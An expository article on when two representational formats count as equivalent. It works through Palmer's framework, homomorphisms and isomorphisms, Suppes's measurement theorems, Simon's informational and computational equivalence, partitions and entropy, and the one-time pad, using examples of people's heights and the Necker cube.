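# Informational and concrete equivalence of representational formats

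## Representation as a mapping between two structures

A representation is something that a person, an animal or a machine uses in place of something else, such as a map in place of a region or a column of figures in place of a year's rainfall. The same state of affairs can usually be represented in many ways, and the results can look completely different. In *Dimensions of Representation*, the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow (1975) recorded a simple scene, a black square standing on one corner, in several ways. One record is a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the scene is dark. Another is a semantic network, which is a set of labelled nodes joined by labelled links. It has a node for the square, nodes for its sides, and pairs of numbers for the endpoints of each side.

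A reader can work out from the network which cells of the grid are dark, and can recover the network from the grid by finding the corners, at least as finely as the grid allows. The two records therefore hold the same information about the square, but they differ in how a reader gets at it. The grid doesn't state the square's size, so a reader has to count cells to get it. The network makes the sides easy to find, but a reader has to calculate whether a given spot is dark. Two representations are informationally equivalent when each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are concretely equivalent when they also carry the information by the same elements, relations and operations. Neither notion has a definite meaning until it is clear what it takes for one thing to represent another and which features of the two have to match.

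### What a theorist has to specify

The psychologist Stephen Palmer took up that question in a 1978 chapter, *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, in which he treated representation as a relation between two worlds. David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, in their survey *Representation in Memory*, report his scheme as a list of five things that a theorist has to specify for any representation:

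1. the represented world, that is, the objects and relations that the representation is about;
2. the representing world, that is, the objects and relations that do the representing, such as symbols, lines or the activity of nerve cells;
3. which aspects of the represented world the representation models;
4. which aspects of the representing world do the modelling;
5. the correspondences between the two worlds.

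Rumelhart and Norman illustrate the list with two stick figures, one taller than the other. A representation here only has to capture which figure is taller. A formula can do this with a symbol for "taller than" and the names of the two figures in the right order. Two lines can do it too, with the longer line representing the taller figure. Two numbers also work, whether the larger number represents the taller figure or the shorter one.

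The represented world and the aspect of interest, relative height, stay the same throughout. The formula, the lines and the numbers differ in their representing worlds and in the aspect that represents relative height: the order of the names in the formula, the length of the lines, and the magnitude of the numbers. The two numerical versions differ only in their correspondences. If the figures are assigned the numbers 5 and 3, a reader can't tell which figure is taller without knowing whether "taller than" corresponds to "greater than" or to "less than". A reader also has to know which aspect of the lines is relevant, since they have a thickness, a colour and a position on the page as well as a length. A reader who took thickness for the relevant aspect would get the heights wrong even though the drawing was accurate.

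Palmer and Kimchi (1986), in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, use a signal from the American Revolution for much the same purpose. Paul Revere and an accomplice agreed that lights in a church window would announce the arrival of British troops, with one light if they came by land and two if they came by sea. The reverse would have worked equally well, as would a red light for land and a blue one for sea, or different numbers of cannon shots, provided that Revere could distinguish the signals from the opposite shore and both men had agreed on their meaning in advance. Swapping the meanings of one light and two changes only the correspondence, whereas using coloured lights introduces a new aspect of the representing world. A mind does not contain two parties who could make such an agreement, so Palmer and Kimchi appeal instead to evolution and learning, through which an organism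 comes to treat an internal signal in a particular way because doing so has worked.

Many correspondences are possible, but not all of them produce a usable representation. Palmer and Kimchi require that true statements about the represented world correspond to true statements about its representation. On a road map, lines represent roads and small circles represent towns. A longer road has a longer line, and if one town is north of another, their circles lie in the matching direction. A traveller can therefore draw conclusions about the country by measuring the map.

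### Structures and the mappings between them

This requirement has an exact mathematical form. A structure is a set of objects together with one or more relations among them. The pair (A, R) denotes a structure with a set of objects A and a relation R that holds between some pairs of them, and (B, S) denotes a second structure of the same kind. A mapping f assigns to each object x in A an object f(x) in B. For example, A could be a group of people and R the relation "at least as tall as", while B is a set of numbers and S is "greater than or equal to".

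The mapping is a homomorphism if it preserves the chosen relations, even if it gives several objects the same image. It is an isomorphism if no two objects share an image, every object in B is the image of something in A, and R holds between x and y exactly when S holds between f(x) and f(y). Any mapping also partitions A by grouping objects that have the same image. This partition shows which objects remain distinct in the representation and which are merged. Under an isomorphism, each object is in its own group.

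Mathematicians use the word "homomorphism" for two conditions, one stronger than the other. In algebra it usually means preservation in one direction, so that if xRy, then f(x)Sf(y). The philosopher Patrick Suppes notes this usage in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure*, but for theories of measurement he requires that xRy if and only if f(x)Sf(y). His homomorphism is therefore an isomorphism without the requirement that different objects have different images. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, uses "homomorphism" for the one-way condition and "strong homomorphism" for the two-way condition.

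A one-way homomorphism can be worthless as a record of what it represents. Suppose every person is assigned the number 1. Whenever one person is at least as tall as another, the first person's number is at least as great as the second's, so the assignment is a one-way homomorphism of "at least as tall as", even though it records nothing about height. The two-way condition excludes this assignment if any two people differ in height, because equal numbers would imply equal heights.

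### Four people and three records of their height

Suppose Ada is 150 cm tall, Ben and Cleo are both 160 cm, and Dan is 180 cm. One record gives their heights in centimetres. Another ranks them from the shortest upwards, so Ada gets 1, Ben and Cleo get 2, and Dan gets 3. A coarser record has only the labels "short" and "tall", divided at 170 cm, so Ada, Ben and Cleo are short and Dan is tall. "Tall" counts as higher than "short". The table shows how each record represents the people and three relations among them.

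| | Centimetres | Ranks | Short or tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Ada; Ben and Cleo; Dan | Ada; Ben and Cleo; Dan | Ada, Ben and Cleo; Dan |
| Order ("at least as tall as") | survives in both directions | survives in both directions | survives from people to labels only |
| Strict order ("taller than") | survives in both directions | survives in both directions | holds from labels to people only |
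| Differences (which of two gaps is the wider) | survive | lost | lost |

Centimetres and ranks each give Ben and Cleo the same value, which loses no information about height because they are equally tall. The labels give Ada the same label as Ben and Cleo, who are ten centimetres taller than she is. The labels therefore preserve the height order in only one direction. If one person is at least as tall as another, their label is at least as high. The converse fails because Ada's label is as high as Ben's, but she is shorter.

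For the strict order, the direction reverses. Ben is taller than Ada but does not have a higher label, so the labels do not preserve "taller than" even in the one-way sense. A reader may still infer from the labels to the people, since anyone labelled "tall" is taller than anyone labelled "short". Both results follow from the fact that any two people are comparable in height. Denying that Ada is at least as tall as Ben therefore means asserting that Ben is taller than Ada, so an inference about one relation becomes the reverse inference about the other.

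The centimetre and rank records have looked alike so far, but they differ in what they preserve about gaps in height. Dan is 20 cm taller than Ben, and Ben is 10 cm taller than Ada, so the first gap is wider in centimetres. In ranks both gaps are 1. The ranks still preserve a weaker comparison for these four people, since a gap at least as wide in centimetres is always at least as wide in ranks, but this holds only by chance. If a fifth person of 165 cm joins the group, the ranks become 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The newcomer is 15 cm taller than Ada and 15 cm shorter than Dan, but two ranks above Ada and only one below Dan. The labels "short" and "tall" preserve even less. They cannot be subtracted until they are coded as numbers, and even then the gap between Ben and Dan comes out equal to the larger gap between Ada and Dan.

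Whether a representation preserves the structure of its domain therefore depends on which relations are specified. The ranks preserve order but not differences. Knowing the partition is not enough to answer the question, since centimetres and ranks produce the same partition even though only centimetres preserve differences.

### When a faithful mapping exists

In the example the numbers were given from the start, but a scientist often begins with comparisons between objects and wants to know whether any assignment of numbers will fit them. A result showing that one does is an example of what Suppes calls a representation theorem. In general, such a theorem shows that every structure satisfying a given theory is isomorphic to some structure in a special class. His example from pure mathematics is Cayley's theorem, which shows that every group is isomorphic to a group of transformations. A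 group is a set with an operation that obeys a few simple axioms and can always be undone, and a transformation is a one-to-one function from a set onto itself. Suppes warns that one can always prove a representation theorem trivially by taking the special class to be all the structures there are, so how interesting a theorem is depends on the class it singles out.

Isomorphism is too strict a requirement for measurement, because distinct physical objects often get the same number. Suppes therefore proves that every finite weak ordering has a two-way homomorphism to an ordering of numbers. A weak ordering, such as "at least as tall as", is a relation that is transitive (if x stands in it to y and y to z, then x stands in it to z) and connected (for any two objects, it holds in at least one direction). To construct the homomorphism, Suppes groups objects that tie with each other into classes,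 orders the classes as their members are ordered, numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each object the number of its class.

Applying the recipe to the four people, starting with the shortest, gives the ranks 1, 2, 2, 3. The recipe first merges Ben and Cleo into one class, which loses an object. It then maps the three classes to the three numbers, which loses nothing more because the two structures are isomorphic. Every two-way homomorphism consists of these two steps, a partition of the objects followed by an isomorphism between the resulting classes and their images.

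The recipe depends on its assumptions. An observer who compares people by eye and cannot see differences of less than a centimetre may find that Eve ties with Finn and Finn with Gus, although Eve is visibly taller than Gus. A two-way homomorphism would have to give Eve and Finn the same number, Finn and Gus the same number, and Eve a greater number than Gus, which is impossible. The recipe can also fail when the set is infinite. Suppes gives the classic counterexample, the points of a plane in dictionary order, where the point with the smaller first coordinate comes first and the second coordinate breaks ties. Suppose some assignment of real numbers preserved this order. On each vertical line, take a lower and an upper point. Their two numbers mark off an interval, and the intervals for different vertical lines never overlap. There would then be uncountably many separate intervals, one for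 each vertical line. The number line has room for only countably many, so no assignment of real numbers can preserve this order.

When a representation exists, it is seldom the only one. Suppes's companion theorem shows that, in the finite case, a strictly increasing function relates any two numerical representations of the same weak ordering. For example, the function that takes 150 to 1, 160 to 2 and 180 to 3 converts the centimetres to ranks, and both represent the order equally well. Suppes derives a test from this result. A statement that uses such numbers has empirical meaning only if its truth stays the same under every permissible change of the numbers.

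In his example, a psychologist has a new test whose scores only rank people by ability. The psychologist conjectures that, of any two people, the one with the lower score divided by age also has the lower IQ. Suppose a 7-year-old scores 3, a 12-year-old scores 7, and the younger child's IQ is not the lower one. Since 3/7 is less than 7/12, the pair refutes the conjecture. But if the scores only rank people, the psychologist could have given the younger child a 6 instead of a 3 and left the 7 unchanged. Then 6/7 is greater than 7/12, and the pair no longer refutes the conjecture, although nothing about the children has changed. The mistake was to use division, an operation in the representing world that corresponds to no relation in the represented world. The third and fourth items on Palmer's list guard against this mistake by requiring the theorist to state which features of the numbers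 do any modelling.

Rizza objects to explaining all representation by homomorphism. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the positions of three islands in a known stretch of sea. She divides the map into 35 sectors and sends a string of 35 digits, with a 1 for each sector that contains an island and a 0 for each that doesn't. The receiver finds the prime factors of 35, draws a grid of five rows and seven columns, and fills it in, recovering the complete message. To Rizza, this suggests that one can recover empirical content from a numerical code without any structure-preserving map, and that homomorphisms are one kind of code among several.

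The string does not preserve nearness in the obvious way. Its seventh and eighth digits are neighbours, but the sectors they stand for lie at opposite edges of the sea. However, digits seven places apart correspond to sectors directly above and below each other, and with that relation in the key, the mapping does preserve position. But if a theorist may define whatever relation on the representing world makes the mapping come out right, structure becomes very easy to preserve. Some philosophers object to structural accounts of representation on the ground that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Rizza's case is best taken as a reason to state the relations before looking for the mapping.

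### Why useful representations merge things

A representation can be isomorphic to what it represents. Without Cleo, who shares Ben's rank, the ranks 1, 2 and 3 are isomorphic to Ada, Ben and Dan under the relation "at least as tall as". But the example works only because the group is small. A scale in whole centimetres has perhaps a hundred values for adults, so it can give thousands of people in a town the same number. A finer ruler would split some of these groups, and might show that Ben and Cleo differ by three millimetres. But it also has a smallest step, so it can still give people of different heights the same number.

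Merging different cases is also much of the purpose of a representation. The glossary of the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, observes that an isomorphic model offers no simplification. Such a model can be useful, for instance to an engineer who wants an electronic substitute for another system, but it is as complex to deal with as the original. A theatre company that keeps one set of costumes for people above 170 cm and another for everybody else needs only the labels "short" and "tall". If it recorded exact heights, it would still have to sort them into those two groups before using them.

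People's knowledge of familiar things seems to work in a similar way. *The Nature of Perceptual Representation* describes an informal study in which Palmer showed four drawings of a building to people who had all worked there for at least two years. One drawing was accurate, and the others differed from it substantially in height-to-width ratio and in the number of windows per floor. The participants could not pick out the accurate drawing and liked it least. Their favorite was the least accurate. Palmer's explanation is that the building stood among other grey concrete buildings of similar style, and people could find it by its position or height alone, so they did not need to know the number of windows.

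An informal study of a single building is weak evidence, and a person might fail such a test because drawings are hard to compare with memories, even good ones. Palmer's more general argument does not depend on the study. A complete representation of an object would let a person distinguish that object from every different object, however similar, and people know few if any things that well. In terms of partitions, a person's representation of the building puts many possible buildings into one group, and the needs of everyday life roughly determine which buildings belong to it.

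A representation can leave things out by merging objects or by omitting them. Bobrow contrasts an aerial photograph with a map. The photograph records everything in its field of view that the lens can resolve, whereas the cartographer chooses what to draw. If two bushes blur into one dark spot, the photograph merges them, because both have the same image. A farm that the cartographer omits has no image, so the mapping is not defined for it. Such omissions are part of choosing the represented world, and a homomorphism preserves relations only among the objects that remain.

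With these qualifications, nearly every useful representation is homomorphic to its domain, meaning that it merges some objects and preserves some relations among the rest. Even the labels "short" and "tall" satisfy the two-way condition for a suitably coarse relation. Ada is not level with Ben under "at least as tall as", but she is under "reaches 170 cm if the other person does", which the labels preserve exactly. The informative part of a claim that a representation is homomorphic is therefore the list of relations it preserves.

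### Comparing two representations with each other

Isomorphism is most useful for comparing two representations, partly because, as Suppes points out, it is symmetric, meaning that if one structure is isomorphic to another, the second is isomorphic to the first. Homomorphism is not symmetric. The four people map onto the three ranks, but no function maps the three ranks onto the four people, since a function gives each rank only one image. This asymmetry is harmless between a domain and its representation, because the representation stands in for the domain and the reverse isn't needed. But sameness between two representations has to hold in both directions.

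The other reason follows from the two steps of a homomorphism. Centimetres and ranks both merge Ben with Cleo, and both are then isomorphic to the resulting groups under the order of height. So they are isomorphic to each other under that order, with 150 corresponding to 1, 160 to 2 and 180 to 3. In general, if two representations have the same partition and both preserve the same relations in the two-way sense, their images are isomorphic with respect to those relations, because each image is isomorphic to the same set of groups.

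Two structures can have the same number of elements without being isomorphic. Under the relation "at least as tall as", Ben and Cleo form one two-member structure, and Ada and Dan form another. The relation holds in both directions between Ben and Cleo but in only one between Ada and Dan, so no pairing of the members makes the structures isomorphic. Mapping Dan to Ben and Ada to Cleo preserves the relation, since Dan is at least as tall as Ada and Ben is at least as tall as Cleo. The reverse mapping does not preserve it, because Cleo is at least as tall as Ben but Ada is not at least as tall as Dan. A one-to-one mapping can therefore preserve a relation in one direction even when the two structures differ.

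Conversely, two isomorphic representations may have quite different elements and operations. Suppes's example pairs the integers under addition with the powers of two under multiplication. The function that takes n to 2ⁿ maps every sum in the first system to a product in the second, since 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ = 2ᵐ × 2ⁿ. One could therefore record masses on a scale where putting two objects together multiplies their numbers, and Suppes sees no mathematical reason to prefer the usual additive scale. Isomorphism holds only relative to the concepts in use, however, and the two systems do not share all the properties that number theorists study.

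In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, Palmer similarly applies isomorphism to the question of whether two people see the same colours. The paper compares the relations among each person's colour experiences, such as whether red is closer to orange than to green, or whether purple appears to contain both red and blue. If all such relations match, the two people have isomorphic colour experiences, though this leaves open what each experience is like in itself.

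Whether two records of height are isomorphic depends on which relations are being compared. Heights of 150, 160 and 180 centimetres are isomorphic to the ranks 1, 2 and 3 if order is the only relation. They are no longer isomorphic if the structure also includes the comparison of differences, because the gap from 160 to 180 is wider than the gap from 150 to 160, while the gaps between successive ranks are equal.

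## Informational equivalence

In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Herbert Simon defined two representations as informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. Isomorphism compares representations under relations that a theorist has chosen beforehand, but informational equivalence seems to need no such choice. Simon's examples include the sentence "Distance equals average velocity times time" and the formula S = vT. He also gives the example of Euclid's geometry of points and lines and analytic geometry, which uses coordinates and equations, provided that both have suitable axioms.

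### Comparing instead of describing

When Simon wrote, psychologists disagreed about whether people store some of their knowledge as mental pictures or all of it in a form closer to sentences. A neutral description of a mental representation would have helped, but he thought no language was entirely neutral, because a language is itself a form of representation. Describing a picture in words produces a second representation, and some features of the description may come from the words. Simon therefore asked how two representations are related rather than what each is like on its own.

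In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, Waszek (2023) takes Simon to call two representations informationally equivalent when an algorithm can translate each into the other, and notes that this test avoids the question of what the representations are about. In Waszek's example, a university shelves its student files by student number and later rearranges them by name. Every file contains both the name and the number, so the archivists can convert either arrangement into the other, and the two are informationally equivalent. If the files had contained only names, and their place on the shelf had been the only record of who enrolled first, rearranging them by name would have destroyed that record.

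Simon illustrates a failure of informational equivalence with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two square faces could be the nearer one. He imagines a system that receives the drawing on a flat retina and stores a three-dimensional interpretation of it. The interpretation lists the cube's vertices, edges and faces, with the face ABCD labelled "front" and the face EFGH labelled "back". The system can always recover the drawing from this list, but it can't recover the list from the drawing because the opposite labels fit the drawing equally well.

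The stored interpretation thus contains more information than the drawing, even though the system received only the drawing. The system added one choice between two possibilities. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023), in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, call such an addition complementary information, meaning the minimum information a reader must add to the poorer record to reconstruct the richer one.

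Simon describes an experiment in which he and Rosenberg showed bilingual people sentences on one subject, half in English and half in French. Asked later whether they had seen a particular sentence, the participants often said yes when they had seen only its translation. Simon concludes that what they stored was not informationally equivalent to what they had read, although they did sometimes remember the wording. This conclusion depends on what is being represented. If the sentences represent facts about the subject, an English sentence and its French translation are equivalent, and a memory of the fact may be equivalent to both. But if what is represented is the list of sentences itself, a memory that doesn't distinguish a sentence from its translation has lost information.

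### Three meanings of "the same information"

The claim that two representations carry the same information can mean that each can be translated into the other, as in Simon's definition. It can also mean that they share structure, preserving the same relations of the represented world, or that they carry the same number of bits of information about that world. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory that measures information in bits, did not expect any single concept of information to serve all the uses people had for the word (*The lattice theory of information*, 1953).

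To define the quantity, suppose that a random process picks an object X from the domain, and that each object x has probability p(x) of coming up. The entropy of X measures how uncertain a reader is about which object it will be:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. Once the reader sees a representation Y of the object, some uncertainty may remain, and H(X|Y) denotes its average. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

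I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information I(X;Y) between an object X and its image Y is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals the entropy H(X) if Y always determines the object. It is also symmetric, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). If a representation gives each object exactly one image, X determines Y, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information is H(Y).

Suppose the process picks one of the four people from the height example, each with probability 1/4. The centimetre record has one value for Ada, one for Ben and Cleo, and one for Dan, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its mutual information with the choice of person is therefore 1.5 bits. The ranks also carry 1.5 bits, and the labels "short" and "tall" carry about 0.81. But a record that shows only whether the person is Ben, Cleo or somebody else also carries 1.5 bits, even though it separates the two people who are equally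 tall and groups the shortest with the tallest.

Two records can carry the same amount of information without sharing any of it. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, and one witness writes down the first result while another writes down the second. Each record carries one bit about the pair of results, but reading the first doesn't help anyone guess the second, so the mutual information between them is zero. Li and Chong (2007), in *A Group Theoretic Model for Information*, use an abstract version of this case with four equally likely outcomes, a, b, c and d. One variable separates a and b from c and d, and the other separates a and c from b and d. Palmer and Kimchi draw a similar distinction for psychology. Bits measure an amount of information, whereas psychologists usually use "information" to mean the thing being measured.

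Two records can have positive mutual information even when they have no particular fact in common. Suppose the second witness writes down only whether there was at least one head. The two records now have a mutual information of about 0.31 bits, because a head on the first toss guarantees a "yes" in the other record. But the only questions that both witnesses could always answer from their own records are trivial. A "yes" can accompany either a head or a tail on the first toss, so the answer would have to be the same whichever way that toss landed. Li and Chong therefore call "mutual information" a misnomer, since the quantity does not naturally correspond to any item of information.

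The number of bits a representation carries also depends on the probabilities. If Dan comes up 97 times in a hundred and each of the others once, the centimetre record carries only about 0.22 bits, although it distinguishes the same people as before. Representations that can be translated into each other always carry the same number of bits, because relabelling the values doesn't change their probabilities. Two representations that carry different numbers of bits are therefore not informationally equivalent, but carrying the same number is not enough to make them equivalent.

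### Same partition, same information

When representations give each object one image, their partitions determine whether they are translatable. Let f and g be two such representations of a domain A. A translation table from f to g is a function h that takes each value used by f to a value used by g, such that g(x) = h(f(x)) for every object x in A. A one-to-one table that covers all of g's values exists exactly when f and g induce the same partition of A.

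Suppose first that there is such a table, h. If f merges two objects x and y, then f(x) = f(y), so h gives the same value for both, and g(x) = g(y). Conversely, if g merges x and y, then h(f(x)) = h(f(y)). Since h never takes two different values to the same one, f(x) = f(y), so f merges them too. The two representations therefore merge exactly the same objects.

Now suppose that f and g have the same partition. For each value b of f, pick any object x with f(x) = b and let h(b) be g(x). The choice of x doesn't matter, because all objects with the value b belong to one group, and g has the same value for every object in that group. Different values of f belong to different groups, and g has different values on different groups, so h is one-to-one. It also covers every value of g, since h(f(x)) = g(x) for every object x.

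If f has the finer partition, the same construction still gives a table from f to g, but the table has no inverse. For example, the stored interpretation of a Necker cube is finer than the drawing, because it separates a cube with ABCD in front from one with EFGH in front, while the drawing merges them. Similarly, the ranks of the four people are enough to work out the labels "short" and "tall", but the labels are not enough to recover the ranks.

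Li and Chong arrive at this notion by considering a message that one person delivers in English and another passes on in German. If the translation is faithful, the message is the same, so a definition of information should not depend on the language. Following Shannon, they define the information in a source as what all its reversible encodings have in common. Delsol and colleagues likewise define the information in a variable X as the class of all variables that are functions of X and of which X is a function. Under these definitions, information is an object that may or may not be the same in two places, and entropy is one of its measurements. *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) points out that such a definition requires no probabilities.

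When every object has a known, nonzero probability, we can still use entropy to test whether two representations are equivalent. The conditional entropy H(f|g) is the uncertainty that remains about f once g is known, and H(g|f) is the uncertainty that remains about g once f is known. Both are zero exactly when each representation can be translated into the other. For the records of the two coin tosses, both are one bit, so neither record can be translated into the other.

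The theorem shows that a table exists, but Simon's definition sometimes requires more. One can write out the table for a finite domain, given enough time, but on an infinite domain there may be a one-to-one function that no algorithm can compute. Two representations related only by such a function would fail the test as Waszek states it.

### Information in the translator

Ranks and centimetres have the same partition, so by the theorem, each can be translated into the other. A reader with the table pairing each rank with a height can work out from the ranks that Dan is 20 cm taller than Ben. A reader without the table can't, because the ranks would be the same if Dan were 161 cm tall. The information about the size of the gap is in the table, so it would be misleading to credit it to the ranks.

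The theorem allowed this because its domain was four particular people whose heights were already fixed. Suppose the domain is instead all the groups of four people whose heights someone might record, and each representation is a complete record of one group. A translator now has to work for every group. Heights of 150, 160, 160 and 180 cm give the ranks 1, 2, 2 and 3, but so do heights of 150, 160, 160 and 161 cm, so no table can convert ranks to centimetres. Centimetres can still be converted to ranks by sorting the heights in each group and numbering them. Centimetres and unrounded inches remain equivalent on the larger domain, because dividing by 2.54 works for every group.

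With the table for the four people, a reader can also recover any relation among their heights from the ranks, including which of two gaps is wider, by looking up the centimetres and subtracting. If such lookups count as relations among the ranks, then any two translatable representations share all their structure. They differ in structure only if the theorist restricts the reader to certain operations, such as subtracting the ranks themselves. Two representations can share a relation even if they are not translatable into each other. The centimetres and the labels both preserve the relation "reaches 170 cm if the other person does", but only the centimetres distinguish Ada's height from Ben's.

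In the extreme case, the translator supplies all the information. If the table listed each person's name beside their height, a reader could answer every question about the heights without looking at the ranks. One way to check a claim that a representation carries some information is therefore to ask how much of that information the decoder would have without it.

### A message and its key

Encryption is a harder case, because the information may be in neither the record nor the translator. According to the textbook *Cryptography*, Gilbert Vernam described the one-time pad, a cipher for telegraph messages, in 1917. People believed for many years that it was unbreakable, but there was no proof until Shannon developed a theory of perfect secrecy more than thirty years later.

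The sender and the receiver share a key, a random string of ones and zeros as long as the message. The sender converts the message to ones and zeros and compares it with the key digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The receiver compares the resulting ciphertext with the key in the same way to recover the message.

Paul Revere's signal would have been encrypted with a one-time pad if he and his accomplice had secretly tossed a coin beforehand to decide what the lights meant. On heads, one light would have meant "by land" and two "by sea", and on tails the reverse. A British officer who saw one light would have learned nothing about the route, even if he knew about the coin toss but not its result. Revere knew the result, so he would have learned the route from the same light.

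In general, for any message and any ciphertext of n digits, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext, and the sender had a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of drawing that key. Every ciphertext is therefore equally likely whatever the message is, so an eavesdropper who intercepts one learns nothing about the message. If M is the message, C the ciphertext and K the key, then I(M;C) = 0. But H(M|C,K) = 0 as well, because the ciphertext and the key together determine the message.

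The key alone, like the ciphertext alone, gives no information about the message, because the sender drew the key at random, independently of the message. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information* (2015) analyses the same pattern in three binary variables, one of which shares no information with either of the others separately but is fully determined by the two together. The information about the message can't be divided between the ciphertext and the key.

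Whether the ciphertext is informationally equivalent to the message depends on the domain. Under one fixed key, different messages give different ciphertexts, so the partitions match and a one-to-one table translates between messages and ciphertexts. If the key varies, the domain consists of pairs of a message and a key. Pairs that differ only in their keys have the same message, and pairs in which a change of key cancels a change of message have the same ciphertext. The partitions therefore differ, and neither the message nor the ciphertext determines the other.

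Someone who has the table of heights already knows a good deal about how tall the people are, but a receiver who has only the key knows nothing about the message until the ciphertext arrives. It is therefore reasonable to say that, for this receiver, the ciphertext carries the information about the message.

The cipher also shows that a representation can preserve structure even if no part alone carries information about what it represents. Suppose Revere's accomplice had to signal on two nights and used the same coin toss for both. An officer who saw one light each night would learn nothing about which route the troops had taken on either night, but he would know that they had taken the same route both times. If the routes were independent and equally likely, that is one bit of information about the two nights together. To prevent this leak, a sender has to use each key only once. Mann (2024),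 in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, argues more generally that relations between the parts of a representation carry a measurable amount of information about relations between the parts of what it represents.

### What the decoder already knows

The Necker cube also has something like a key. Simon suggests that a system might interpret the drawing by starting at one corner and following a fixed convention about which edges run backwards. Starting at corner B would put face ABCD in front, and starting at corner H would put EFGH in front. Someone who knew both the convention and the starting corner could reconstruct the stored interpretation from the drawing, so for this person the two representations would be equivalent.

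Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, restate the definition of informational equivalence in terms of inference. Two representations are equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. In their models of people solving physics problems, the problem is on paper, but the laws of physics are in the solver's memory. What someone can infer from the page therefore depends on which laws they know, so two pages that are equivalent for a physicist may not be for a beginner.

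Informational equivalence therefore depends on the domain, the relations considered and what the decoder already knows. For a reader who has the table for Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, their ranks are equivalent to their heights in centimetres. A reader who knows only that higher ranks belong to taller people can recover the order of any group's heights from their ranks, but not the differences between those heights.

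## Concrete equivalence

A list of people's heights sorted by name and the same list sorted by height are informationally equivalent, because re-sorting either one produces the other. But the tallest person is at the end of the list sorted by height, whereas finding them in the list sorted by name requires checking every entry. Concrete equivalence requires the same elements, relations and operations as well as the same information, so the two lists are not concretely equivalent.

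Concrete equivalence is not a standard term, and usage varies. The nearest established notion is Palmer's complete equivalence, which also requires more than shared information. Simon's computational equivalence is weaker. It holds if a system can extract the same information from each representation with about the same amount of computation, however differently the two are built.

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat, who studied animal memory, held that a description of a representational system must specify five things. The domain is the range of situations the system applies to, and the content is the set of features it preserves. The code is the set of rules that relate features of the representation to features of the represented world. The medium is the physical material, and the dynamics are how the system changes over time. For example, heights in centimetres and heights in inches,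 written in the same ink, differ only in code, while a bar chart in ink and its copy in chalk differ in medium.

Concrete equivalence requires the same domain, content and code, but the media need to match only in the aspects that represent the content. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo make this point about maps in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, where the printed shapes and colours of a map matter but the type of paper does not. The two bar charts are therefore concretely equivalent if readers compare the bars in the same way.

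### Grades of sameness

The way computers store lists illustrates the difference between computational and concrete equivalence. A computer that lists a town's inhabitants in order of height could store the names in consecutive memory locations and find the next name by adding one to the current address. Or it could scatter the names and store, beside each one, the address of the next. In Simon's example of this second method, the symbol X is in location 17, and location 18 holds the number 25, which is the address of the next symbol, Y.

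Both methods take about one step to get from a name to its successor, so they are computationally equivalent for a program that only moves along the list one name at a time. They are not concretely equivalent, because "next" corresponds to neighbouring locations in consecutive storage and to a stored number in scattered storage. Reaching the hundredth name also takes more steps with scattered storage, where a program has to follow 99 addresses, than with consecutive storage, where it can calculate the address at once.

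Simon also gave an extended definition, under which the amounts of computation may differ by a constant factor. His example is two IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, which worked in essentially the same way although one was much faster. Every operation took longer on the slower machine by the same factor. If computation is measured by time, concretely equivalent records on the two machines could satisfy only the extended definition. Simon needed this definition to compare computer simulations with people, since brains and computers perform their basic operations at different speeds.

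| Grade | What the two representations have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical identity | material, arrangement and use | two prints of one bar chart, read in the same way |
| Concrete equivalence | elements, relations and operations | a bar chart in ink and its copy in chalk |
| Computational equivalence | the same answers at about the same cost, or at costs in a fixed proportion | consecutive and scattered storage of a list, for a program that only moves to the next name |
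| Informational equivalence | each can be constructed from the other | a list sorted by name and the same list sorted by height |

Each grade in the table implies the ones below it. The top row has to include "use" because readers who assume opposite correspondences get opposite answers from identical prints.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic representation

Palmer called a representation intrinsic if its representing relation obeys the constraints of the represented relation by its own nature, and extrinsic if it obeys them only because someone has imposed rules. *Formal notations are diagrams* (Landy and Goldstone, 2007) quotes his definition of an intrinsic representation as one whose representing relation has "the same inherent constraints as its represented relation". According to *A Central Problem In Representing Human Knowledge In Artificial Systems* (Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach, 1983),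 the representing relation in an extrinsic representation has an arbitrary inherent structure, while the represented relation does not.

"Taller than" is asymmetric, since two people can't each be taller than the other, and transitive, since anyone taller than Ben is also taller than everyone shorter than Ben. The same constraints hold for "longer than" among lines. If someone draws a line for Ben that is longer than Ada's, and a line for Dan that is longer than Ben's, then Dan's line is necessarily longer than Ada's, and nobody has to add or check that fact separately.

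Now suppose the record consists of two statements, "Dan is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ada". It does not include "Dan is taller than Ada", so a reader needs a rule to infer it: if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. Nothing about ink prevents someone from adding "Ada is taller than Dan", so a second rule has to exclude that. With both rules, the statements give the same order as the lines, so the two records are informationally equivalent for a reader who uses the lines only for order. They are not concretely equivalent, because the reader compares lengths in one and applies rules to sentences in the other.

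Statements are less constrained than lines, which is sometimes useful. They can record that Dan is taller than both Ada and Ben without specifying how Ada and Ben compare, whereas a drawing of three lines has to make Ada's line longer than Ben's, shorter, or equal. Statements can also record who likes whom, a relation that is neither asymmetric nor transitive, so line lengths can't represent it in the same way. Lindsay (1989), in *Qualitative Geometric Reasoning*, notes that descriptions may be incomplete, inaccurate or impossible to draw, such as one that puts a point both above and below another.

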